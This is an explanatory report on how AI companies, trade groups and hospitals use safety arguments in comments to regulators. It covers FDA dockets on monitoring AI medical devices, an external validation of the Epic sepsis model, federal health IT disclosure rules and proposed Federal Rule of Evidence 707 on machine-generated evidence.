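# Safety arguments in AI companies' comments to regulators

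## How regulators take comments, and the safety arguments companies make in them

Before a public body sets rules for artificial intelligence, it usually publishes its plan and asks for written views. Each submission is called a comment, and the public file that holds the proposal, the comments and any official answers is called a docket. Companies that develop or sell the AI systems (vendors) often comment, as do trade associations on behalf of their member companies. Many of these comments contain a safety argument, which is a claim that the rule, or its absence, would change how much harm people suffer. A company that makes a safety argument is appealing to the goal the regulator is already pursuing, which it doesn't do when it complains about cost or competitiveness.

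The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices once they are in clinical use. In late 2025, AdvaMed, a trade association for medical device makers, replied that duplicative or prescriptive monitoring requirements risked "undermining both patient safety and innovation", according to the trade news site MedTech Dive.

AdvaMed's members build the devices, so they may know of a danger that officials cannot see. But they would also pay for the monitoring, which gives them a reason to make that claim whether or not it is true. How a regulator should treat the claim depends partly on the law, because the procedure under which a comment is submitted determines whether officials have to consider it, answer it, or defend their answer in court.

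### What a US agency owes a commenter

The standard US procedure is notice and comment. The *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946 requires an agency to announce a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments". The agency must consider the relevant material and include with the final rule a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Comment periods normally last 30 to 60 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*.

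*The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that courts, not the statute, created agencies' duty to write replies to comments. For decades, judges treated an ignored objection as a sign that the agency had not reasoned properly. Then in 2015, in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n*, the Supreme Court described the reply as a step in the procedure itself: an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments".

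To decide whether a comment is "significant", courts commonly ask whether it is relevant and whether the agency would have to change the rule if it accepted the point. Agencies need not answer comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. This test is hard to apply in practice, and Levin gives an example in which two appeals courts read the same comment differently. A land conservancy had warned the Treasury that a tax rule might discourage people from donating land rights for conservation. One court held that the Treasury's answer was too cursory. The other held that the Treasury owed no answer, because the conservancy had not made clear how its worry connected to the provision. An agency very probably has to answer a safety argument from a vendor that names the provision, the fault that provision would keep in use and the patients at risk, but it may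 not have to answer a general warning that safety will suffer.

A court can block a rule, at least temporarily, if the agency fails to answer an important objection. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a single air pollution plan that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had designed for 23 states. Commenters had warned that the agency would need to redo its cost-effectiveness analysis if some states dropped out. After litigation, twelve states did, and they accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions the plan was meant to address. The EPA kept the same measures for the remaining states without explaining why they still made sense. The Court voted five to four to suspend enforcement against the challengers while their case went on. It found that the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer, but did not hold that the commenters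 were right about the costs. Justice Barrett, dissenting, found the objection in only one comment in a large file and thought that even that comment was ambiguous.

The duty to respond therefore helps commenters who have a good point, as well as those with the money to raise many points. Levin lists better-informed decisions among its benefits and slower rulemaking among its drawbacks, and reports that administrative lawyers generally seem to regard it as a normal and valid part of the system.

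Many rules never go through the procedure. The statute exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy, which include much of what agencies issue as guidance. It also exempts matters relating to grants, benefits and contracts, and lets agencies skip the procedure for "good cause", such as an emergency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reports in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that 128 of the 1,177 major rules published between January 2013 and January 2025 were interim or direct final rules with no prior proposal. Many of these were pandemic measures. Agencies asked for comments afterwards on nearly all the interim rules.

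The exceptions have since grown more important. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31 percent of final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 had no notice and comment. That count covers all final rules, so it is not directly comparable with the audit office's figure. They also report that in March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, dropped its policy, in place since 1971, of inviting comment even on grant, benefit and contract rules that the statute exempts. But in 2026 a federal district court struck down parts of an immigration appeals rule that the Justice Department had put into effect before taking comments. The government has appealed.

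### Requests for information, court rules and EU consultations

An agency issues a request for information to gather views before any rule exists, and it has no duty to answer the comments. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) was such a request. The agency wrote that the document was "for discussion purposes only" and proposed no change of policy. It said it intended to consider every comment that arrived by 1 December 2025, but without a rule there would be no statement of reasons and nothing for a court to review. AdvaMed argued against requirements that the FDA had not proposed. If the FDA does propose them, it will owe AdvaMed a reply only if AdvaMed makes its case again in the new docket.

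Federal courts write their own rules of procedure and evidence, including rules that could govern AI-generated evidence, through committees of the Judicial Conference, their policy-making body. An advisory committee drafts a change, and a standing committee must approve it for publication. Under the Judicial Conference's procedures, the public then normally has at least six months to comment, and the advisory committee holds hearings if enough witnesses ask to speak. The advisory committee's reporter, who drafts its texts, summarises the comments. If the committee goes ahead, it must send the standing committee a report on the comments, an explanation of any changes and an account of the competing considerations. According to U.S. Courts' *How the Rulemaking Process Works*, the Judicial Conference then recommends the change, the Supreme Court adopts it by order before 1 May, and it takes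 effect no earlier than 1 December unless Congress passes a law to stop, change or delay it.

On paper, this process gives commenters a longer window and a fuller written record than notice and comment does. It is weaker in one respect, because a breach of the procedures does not invalidate the committee's actions. A company therefore cannot overturn the rule on the ground that the committee overlooked its safety argument.

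In the European Union, the main opportunity to comment comes while the European Commission is preparing a law, before the European Parliament and the Council of the EU amend and adopt it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)178* (2019) records a commitment to consult for 12 weeks on all new proposals. Contributors to Euronews (2026) pointed out that, under the Commission's guidelines, it should tell participants how far it took their input into account and why it set certain suggestions aside. The contributors wanted the Commission to email its summary report to everyone who took part, but conceded that it could not answer every submission individually.

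These commitments rest on guidelines that the Commission wrote and can rewrite, and it began rewriting them in 2026. More than 60 civil society groups, unions and academics objected that the overhaul would make consultations easier to skip. In *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026), The Good Lobby, one of those groups, summarises the Commission's reply that urgent shortcuts will stay exceptional and that "no single group can dominate policymaking". The Good Lobby was not persuaded. It says the Commission replaced broad consultation on recent packages of simplification laws with narrower formats aimed at business. In *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026), the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society backed simpler rules but asked for stronger evidence and clearer safeguards.

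### What companies know, and what they choose to tell

Regulators ask for comments partly because companies have information that regulators lack. Some of this information is basic. The FDA asked which measures of safety and reliability companies use in real clinical settings, what tools they use to monitor devices, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. It noted that developers evaluate many AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which do not predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* that the device company Olympus told the FDA that manufacturers already collect device logs and complaint information. Vendors also know their own test results, the near misses that never became public, and what their engineers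 can build.

Companies also claim this expertise themselves. In another docket, on AI rules that the White House might remove, AdvaMed (2025) called itself "uniquely well-positioned" to advise because its members had been making AI-enabled devices for over 25 years. That is a fair claim to expertise, but the members also gain when a rule is light or applies to someone else, and the procedure doesn't require them to provide the data an outsider would need to check their argument. The FDA told commenters that they could choose which questions to answer.

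Companies don't have this freedom in mandatory reports. US law requires device manufacturers to report certain malfunctions, injuries and deaths, even when these weaken a company's argument. The regulator decides what information the form collects, but the reports can still miss some risks. The American Hospital Association complained to the FDA that the form has no fields for AI-specific risks.

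Comments also differ from lobbying and from testimony. Lobbyists work largely in private meetings, where rivals cannot hear or contest their claims. Witnesses before a legislature testify in public and take questions from politicians who are writing a statute, but no agency owes them a reasoned reply. Anyone can usually read a comment, a point that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) stresses in its study of US dockets on AI. To protect this openness, U.S. Courts guidance tells people not to send submissions on a rule directly to committee members, and staff place what they receive on the docket. Most agencies separate officials from commenters less strictly, and officials often talk to affected companies well before they publish a proposal. The docket is therefore a good record of what companies were willing to argue in public, but it shows only some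 of their attempts to influence the rule.

### Five safety arguments

Most of the safety arguments that companies make against rules take one of five forms. The examples here are invented.

- The lost-benefit argument is that a rule keeps back a product safer than what people use now. A company whose software reads chest scans writes that a year of extra review would mean a year of tumours that tired radiologists miss and its software would have caught.
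- According to the update-delay argument, reviewing every change slows down safety fixes. A hospital software vendor writes that its engineers can correct a dosing error overnight, but that the planned approval process would leave the error in use for three months.
- The substitution argument concerns what people do instead: the rule drives users or developers to less safe alternatives. A chatbot company warns that strict age checks will send teenagers to foreign services that have no filters.
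- In the duplication argument, existing rules already cover the risk, so a new one diverts effort from safety. A maker of insulin pumps objects that a separate AI log would occupy the same staff who investigate pump failures under the current rules.
- The disclosure-risk argument is that publishing the required information would help attackers or harm security. A developer writes that a public description of its misuse filter would show criminals how to get around it.

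One comment can combine several of these arguments. AdvaMed mainly argued duplication, saying that the FDA's existing quality rules, which govern how manufacturers design devices and handle complaints, already served the same purpose.

Companies and other organisations with money at stake also use safety arguments to support rules, particularly rules that others would have to follow. In the same FDA docket, the American Hospital Association cited bias and declining accuracy as reasons to require monitoring, and asked the FDA to make manufacturers responsible for it. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which do not change on their own, might need no monitoring after approval, while models that keep learning in use might need special controls. Both positions are technically defensible. The hospital association's proposal would also spare hospitals the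 work of monitoring, and the manufacturers' proposal would favour companies that sell locked models.

### Regulatory capture

Taken far enough, this self-interest can raise concerns about regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry's influence turns policy against the public interest. The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account concerns rules that are too strict, such as licensing requirements that established companies support because newcomers cannot meet them. Later scholars extended the idea to rules that are too weak. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, it is not capture when a vendor talks a regulator out of a harmful rule, or when officials write a bad rule with no help from industry.

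Industry influence alone therefore does not prove capture. A final rule that matches what one company requested does not prove it either, because the company may have been right, a point that Tran and colleagues take from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Comments can also contribute to capture less visibly, when companies submit so much material, or material so complex, that they gain control over the decision (information capture).

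The condition about the public interest is harder to establish. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many disliked how much influence it had. The majority worried more about rules being too weak than too strict. They named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

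## Medical AI: monitoring devices after approval and disclosing how clinical software works

The FDA reviews AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale. Most manufacturers use the 510(k) pathway, in which they show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires much more evidence, and new kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo pathway. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counts over 1,240 authorised AI-enabled devices, more than 96 percent of which came through 510(k).

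Each pathway ends in a decision about one version of a product. That suits a hip implant better than software, because a developer can retrain a model whenever new data come in, and a model's accuracy can fall even if nobody changes it. Device makers wanted more freedom to make changes. When the FDA turned to falling accuracy, they told the agency that its existing rules were enough.

### Approving updates in advance

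Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. It collects images from a new brand of scanner, retrains the model and finds that the new version misses fewer tumours. If the change needs a new FDA review, hospitals will keep using the weaker version until the review ends. This is the update-delay argument, and the FDA largely accepted it from the start. In an April 2019 discussion paper on changes to AI-based software, the agency wrote that it had so far authorised mostly locked algorithms, and that under its usual approach many changes to a learning model might need a new review. It asked for comments on a way to avoid this.

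The argument is stronger for retraining than for urgent repairs. FDA guidance from 2017 calls for a new 510(k) when a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A fix that only returns a device to the specification the FDA cleared generally doesn't need one. A company can therefore often correct a coding error at once, but it may have to wait before releasing a model it has retrained to perform better. AdvaMed's *Artificial Intelligence in Medtech Overview* (2024) overstates the burden when it says that "any algorithm modifications must be approved by the FDA".

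The FDA's remedy is the predetermined change control plan, in which the agency authorises a set of future changes together with the device itself. McDermott Will & Emery's *CDRH Looks Ahead With FY 2025 Proposed Guidance Agenda* lists the three parts that the FDA suggested in its 2023 draft guidance: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their impact. For the chest scan software, the process would run like this:

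1. The company describes the change it has in mind, such as retraining the model on images from two more brands of scanner.
2. It writes the protocol. This sets out which images it will collect, how it will retrain and test the model, which statistics it will use, and how accurate the new version must be before anyone uses it.
3. It assesses the impact. Better results on the new scanners might come with worse results on the old ones, for example, and the company explains how it would detect and limit that.
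4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the marketing submission for the device.
5. Once the device is on sale, the company retrains the model and runs the tests. If the new version meets the targets, the company records the results in its own files and releases it without a new submission. If the version falls short, the plan gives no permission to release it.

A change outside the plan still needs the FDA's attention. Yoo and Bailey write in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that it could go through a "focused review" or a new submission.

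The FDA authorised the first of these plans in 2020, according to a client alert from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress first gave them a statutory basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. Normally the maker of an approved device must file a supplement before making a significant change. But the maker doesn't need one for a change consistent with the plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The statute makes a matching exception for 510(k) devices. A plan can also carry conditions on labelling, notifying users, and how well the changed device must perform.

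The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and another final version, which covers all three pathways, in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the August version explains what a plan must include, which labelling and quality duties apply, and when a change still triggers a new submission. The guidance is not binding, so the legal requirements come from the statute.

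The update-delay argument was useful here because it identified a specific delay that the agency could shorten without giving up review altogether. But the remedy is limited because a company can only plan for changes it foresees, so a weakness that appears unexpectedly after launch may fall outside the plan. Plans are also meant for changes that keep a device within its intended use. The American Hospital Association complained to the FDA about the cost of adding new uses, arguing that a developer whose software can detect several conditions generally has to file several 510(k) applications for the same technology. In the association's view, this delays safe uses of the software, and developers often pass the application fees on to hospitals.

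In an ordinary submission, the FDA examines test results for the version that patients will encounter, but when a manufacturer changes a device under a plan, the agency has examined the test method and the manufacturer judges the results. If the method has a flaw that neither side noticed, it may first show up in hospitals already using the new version. Monitoring devices after release therefore becomes more valuable as updates get faster.

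### Device makers on monitoring

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing an AI device throughout its life. The agency wrote that performance in real use "may change or degrade over time, presenting a risk to patients", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. It advised manufacturers to have a plan for detecting and responding to such changes. Yoo and Bailey write that the plan would contain procedures for measuring performance, a process for finding the cause of a decline (such as new equipment or a different patient population), and a way to get corrections to users. They thought the FDA might later require such plans in submissions.

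Eglovitch (2025) reports in *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* that AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association asked for revisions to the FDA's draft guidance. Both wanted it brought into line with the agency's other AI guidance, and industry commenters found it too focused on complex AI devices, with nothing for simpler ones.

On 30 September 2025 the FDA opened docket FDA-2025-N-4203, the request for information on real-world performance described in the previous section. The request worried some lawyers. In *Request for Comments*, Newberger (2025) asked whether the FDA would try to require monitoring for devices it had already authorised without it, and under what legal authority. She noted that many of the FDA's questions seemed to call for confidential information. She encouraged manufacturers to comment that duties after approval should be the same for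 all device types, arguing that special duties for AI would require a change in the statute. She also offered her firm's help in writing the comments.

The FDA received more than 100 comments. The main device associations took the position Newberger had recommended, but gave different reasons. AdvaMed, which preferred the existing quality rules, wrote that the FDA should not "build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI", according to RAPS. It asked for an approach based on risk and international standards. The patient monitor maker Masimo also supported a risk-based approach, and the endoscope maker Olympus objected to "creating parallel frameworks".

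Before the FDA asked, AdvaMed (2024) had already called the existing rules "fully able to ensure the safety and effectiveness" of AI devices, whether locked or adaptive, in a set of AI principles. That position may still be correct, but it isn't evidence that companies examined the methods the FDA was considering and found a danger in them.

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association made the duplication argument in a form that the FDA could check. It named the parts of the international quality standard ISO 13485 that it thought already covered monitoring:

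- clause 8.2.1, on monitoring and measuring feedback
- clause 8.2.2, on handling complaints
- section 8.3, on products that don't meet their specification
- section 8.5, on improvement, including through surveillance of devices on the market

These rules will catch some failures of AI devices. If chest scan software crashes or marks a rib as a tumour, a radiologist can complain and the manufacturer must deal with it. A gradual loss of accuracy is harder to catch. If the software once found 90 of every 100 tumours and now finds 80, no single radiologist is likely to notice, because the decline shows up only when someone compares the software's output with later diagnoses for many patients. A manufacturer could make that comparison under its existing surveillance programme, but the association's list doesn't include a duty to do so. The FDA would need to know how many manufacturers already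 make the comparison before it could tell whether a new requirement would duplicate their work.

RAPS reports that the problems FDA inspectors recorded most often under the new quality regulation involved risk management, outsourcing and purchasing, and the handling of complaints and feedback. The inspections covered device makers in general, so the findings are not specific to AI, but two of the listed clauses do concern feedback and complaints.

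In the passages that RAPS and MedTech Dive quote, neither association explained how extra monitoring would injure a patient. It could do so if engineers filled in AI reports when they should be investigating faults. A company could support that claim with figures for staff hours and its backlog of investigations. Without such figures, it is hard to distinguish the claim that duplicative rules undermine safety from the claim that they cost money.

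The Health Innovation Alliance, a coalition that includes patient advocates and health care providers, also asked the FDA to keep its existing framework, but conceded more. It suggested that the right controls could range from lighter oversight for low-risk administrative software to mandatory studies after approval for high-risk devices.

### Why locking a model does not keep it accurate

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association's suggested exemption for locked models has some basis, since a locked model can't learn something harmful from the patients it encounters. But the FDA had asked mainly about declines in performance caused by changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and hospital infrastructure. A locked model can become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners, for example.

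An exemption for locked models would also cover most of the market, because most AI devices reached the market with locked algorithms, according to AdvaMed's 2024 overview. The manufacturers' association presented monitoring as a measure for special circumstances. If the FDA agreed, it would collect little information about the devices that hospitals use. A narrower exemption would be easier to defend. It could, for instance, require a manufacturer to show that its device receives the same kind of input everywhere and that its accuracy has held steady across hospitals for several years.

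### Hospitals and patients

Hospitals don't sell medical AI devices, but they treat the patients whom a faulty device would harm. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to set standards for vendors, including performance measures, thresholds that would trigger further evaluation, and a requirement to tell users how a device is performing. Manufacturers might have to revalidate their devices periodically or monitor them continuously, depending on the risk. The association argued that hospitals often can't find flaws themselves because the models are opaque, and that many rural hospitals lack the staff to look for them.

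The comment also protects hospitals. In it, the association asked the FDA to minimise the burden on "end users", which in practice means hospitals and their staff. It warned that a separate monitoring framework could add "redundancy and inefficiency", an argument similar to AdvaMed's about duplication. It also asked the FDA to confirm that monitoring standards would not apply to administrative tools or to clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians recommendations). The law already excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device, if the clinician can review the recommendation independently. The association added that such tools often serve a particular need for a short time, perhaps six months, and that extra requirements could delay them.

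Hospitals thus supported monitoring when vendors would do it, and opposed it for a class of tools that they might have to monitor themselves. The FDA therefore can't treat them as neutral judges of the device makers' claims, though the hospitals' evidence about opaque models may still be right. The American College of Surgeons similarly favoured monitoring but assigned it to vendors, not surgeons.

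If vendors were solely responsible for monitoring, hospitals would still have to share data, even if the vendor paid for the analysis. The causes of decline that the FDA listed mostly arise inside hospitals, as do the records that show whether the software was right. A vendor that doesn't know about a new scanner or a changed referral policy may see that performance has dropped but not know why.

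AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025), a newsletter of the US professional society for medical informatics, describes a comment in which AMIA supported continuous monitoring and called for institutions to share data and pool their reports. AMIA also wanted the FDA to consider clinical outcomes, usability and differences between groups of patients as well as accuracy.

Patients who commented described harms that neither companies nor hospitals had stressed. Andrea Downing, president of the patient rights group the Light Collective, wrote that a misfiring device can mean "extra visits, extra tests" and confusion about why a care plan has changed. The usual performance measures rarely include these burdens. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who lives with a chronic condition, asked that patients be told when AI plays a part in decisions about their care and when a company updates the model.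 Both requests would create work for vendors and hospitals. The quality rules that the device associations prefer centre on the manufacturer's own processes, so they wouldn't necessarily meet either request.

### What the FDA did next

The FDA has not issued a monitoring requirement based on the docket. Its January 2025 draft guidance would have been the obvious place to at least recommend monitoring, but the FDA put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its guidance plans for fiscal year 2026. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, said that her staff were still working through comments on the draft and planned to finish it (MedTech Dive, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is again among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

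At the start of 2026, the FDA changed two guidance documents without prior announcement, exempting some wellness features and some decision support tools from device regulation. The American Hospital Association had asked for a change in this direction in a comment a month earlier, but the administration was pursuing deregulation anyway, so the timing is weak evidence that the comment had any effect.

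In August 2026, the FDA opened another docket, on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* again carried a notice that it was for discussion only and proposed no policy. The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Covington reports that the FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if manufacturers monitored their devices closely afterwards.

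The American Hospital Association had proposed a similar trade in 2025, suggesting that developers submit detailed monitoring plans in return for fewer 510(k) applications. The duplication argument would be much weaker under this arrangement, because monitoring would replace some of the evidence a company now gathers before approval. Companies that call monitoring a burden might accept it if it let them sell products sooner. The risk would shift to the first patients to use the device, who would depend on the monitoring to work.

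This docket drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One came from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, developers of large AI models and hospitals. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports sorting devices by independence and harm, and opens with the lost-benefit argument that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. This is more careful than a warning against strict rules alone, because it concedes that lax rules could also set the technology back. But it gives no estimate of how many patients would wait, or for what. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, and notes that the 2019 discussion paper led to key guidance only several years later.

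The most concrete step has been an FDA contract with ECRI, a nonprofit organisation that studies health care safety, to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals. ECRI's head announced the contract in November 2026 but gave no timetable or contract value, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI (2026) confirmed the award in December. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data, and publish its findings in evaluation reports and interactive dashboards. Yesil also reports that more than 1,600 AI devices have been authorised.

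This approach places no new duty on manufacturers, so the associations have little to object to. It could also test their argument that existing quality rules suffice. That argument will look much stronger if ECRI finds declines in accuracy that manufacturers had already detected and corrected, while any declines they missed will give the FDA the evidence it lacked in 2025. The results may overstate how well the devices usually perform, however, because hospitals with the staff to take part probably also run their software more carefully than others do.

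ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, also questioned hospitals' common safeguard of having a clinician check the software's output. If a radiologist only glances at an X-ray that software has already interpreted, the hospital doesn't learn how often such checks catch a serious error. He advised hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a device out of use, a decision no vendor can make for them.

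### A sepsis model and its published accuracy

Much of the AI in hospitals never goes through the FDA. Companies that sell electronic health record systems also supply models that use the records to predict which patients will deteriorate. For years, hospitals had to rely largely on the vendors to learn how well these models worked. A 2021 study of a model from Epic, one of the largest US vendors of record systems, found a large gap between the vendor's performance figures and the model's performance in a hospital.

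The Epic Sepsis Model gave patients a score for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked its scores against the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, about 7 percent.

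The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

If the hospital had raised alerts at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model would have missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity (the share of cases it caught) would have been 33 percent. It would have produced alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays, and only 12 percent of those alerts would have been for patients who developed sepsis. Alerts are most useful for patients whom doctors haven't yet treated. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7 percent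 of all sepsis cases.

Epic disputed the study. It said that the researchers had applied a hypothetical threshold without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that customers could already see the model's formula and accuracy figures. The first objection has some merit. The study covered one hospital, and doctors disagree about exactly when sepsis begins, so another definition would have given different numbers. But a different threshold can't explain the gap in the area under the curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. As for the second objection, patients and outside researchers could not see the formula or the accuracy figures, and the model performed worse in Michigan than the figures given to customers indicated.

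The model was also locked, but its behaviour changed when the patients changed. In a separate 2021 analysis of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. Some of the rise was probably justified, since patients with COVID-19 were often very ill. Even so, nurses and doctors had to answer many more alerts per patient from an unchanged model, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that locked models need no monitoring.

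Epic later revised the model. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, which show that a doctor already suspects an infection. It had also begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results therefore can't be used to judge the current version.

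### The federal rule on disclosure, and the proposal to withdraw it

The federal health IT office, part of the same department as the FDA, certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare payment rules push hospitals and doctors to use certified systems, so vendors effectively need it. In April 2023, the office proposed to make disclosure about predictive models a condition of certification. It issued the final rule, HTI-1, that December.

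From January 2025, HTI-1 required certified systems to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each predictive model supplied by the system's developer. These include the model's purpose, training data and accuracy, the results of any fairness tests, and how the developer maintains it. The developer must also disclose whether anyone has validated the model on outside data. HTI-1 doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require outside validation. But a hospital considering a sepsis model could at least have seen that the only accuracy figures came from the vendor.

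Commenters objected that the proposal could expose intellectual property and would make record-system developers answer for other companies' models. Neither objection is a safety argument. The first differs from the disclosure-risk argument because the harm would be to the developer's business and would not involve an attacker. The second persuaded the office to narrow the rule. The proposal had covered other companies' models that merely connected to a certified system, while the final text makes developers responsible for the models they supply themselves. As a result, developers did not have to describe models they knew little about, but hospitals got less information about products from companies outside the certification programme.

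In December 2025, the office proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these disclosure requirements, which it called "model cards". It presented the change as part of a broad effort to reduce the regulatory burden on developers by dropping more than half of all certification criteria. Comments closed on 27 February 2026. The proposal alone doesn't cancel the existing requirements. Unlike the FDA's two requests for information, HTI-5 went through notice and comment, so the office must answer significant objections before it can make the removal final. A commenter could cite the Michigan results in one such objection, since they show the risk to a hospital that has only the vendor's own figures.

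## AI-generated evidence in US courts: proposed Rule 707

In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would require anyone who offers a computer program's conclusion as evidence to show that it is reliable. A defendant in a criminal trial may have only one chance to challenge such a conclusion, and the witness who presents it may be unable to explain it. If the conclusion is wrong, a jury could convict an innocent person or deny compensation to an injured one.

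The proposal prompted a version of the lost-benefit argument. If courts always require a human expert, they may one day exclude a machine that is more accurate than the experts. This argument came mainly from lawyers and academics, whereas vendors were prominent among those warning against strict rules in the FDA's dockets.

### How a machine's conclusion can avoid the test for experts

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. Before an expert can testify, the judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. Judges also consider factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, such as whether anyone has tested the method and how often it gives wrong answers.

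An expert who relies on AI has to pass the same test. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded the opinion of a damages expert who had used two software tools to value patents. He couldn't explain how one of them calculated its scores.

If a party offers the software's output without an expert, Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the advisory committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a party might present the output through a witness who merely "pressed the button", or through no witness at all. The hearsay rule probably doesn't help the other side, because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

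To authenticate an item under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. For some computer records, a written certificate is enough.

The agenda book for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) discusses *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a prosecution for embezzling mail. A woman testified that she had mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her own address and followed it to the defendant's home. She couldn't say how the device worked, but she had tried it once before, and the appeals court held that this was enough to authenticate the AirTag evidence. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, commented that her evidence was sufficient only because the standard for authenticity is low.

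The judge in *United States v. Gogic* (2025) reached the opposite result. Prosecutors in a drug trafficking case offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted. The defence argued that the police had used several programs, probably including AI, to decrypt and organise the messages. The prosecutors had only a certificate describing in general terms how the files had been copied, and the judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further evidence that they were accurate. The existing rules can therefore exclude unexplained output, although Capra thought it risky to rely on the authenticity rules for this.

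### What the August 2025 text would require

The published rule covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments", and the committee's explanatory note gave a thermometer and an electronic scale as examples.

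Suppose a shop camera films a robbery. A police employee uploads a blurred still to a face recognition program, which returns the defendant's photograph with a high similarity score. At trial, the prosecutor calls the employee to testify. The employee can describe how to upload a picture but doesn't know how the program compares faces or how often it picks the wrong person.

Under the current rules, the judge might let the jury hear about the match if the employee says that the program generally works. Under Rule 707, the judge would first ask whether a person who compared the two faces and declared a match would be giving expert testimony. That person probably would be, so the prosecutor would have to meet the four requirements. The note suggests asking whether the program's training data represent the population involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the program in similar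 circumstances. Good results on passport photographs would be weak evidence that the program can match a blurred still. Since the employee can't answer these questions, the prosecutor would have to find convincing studies, call an expert or do without the match.

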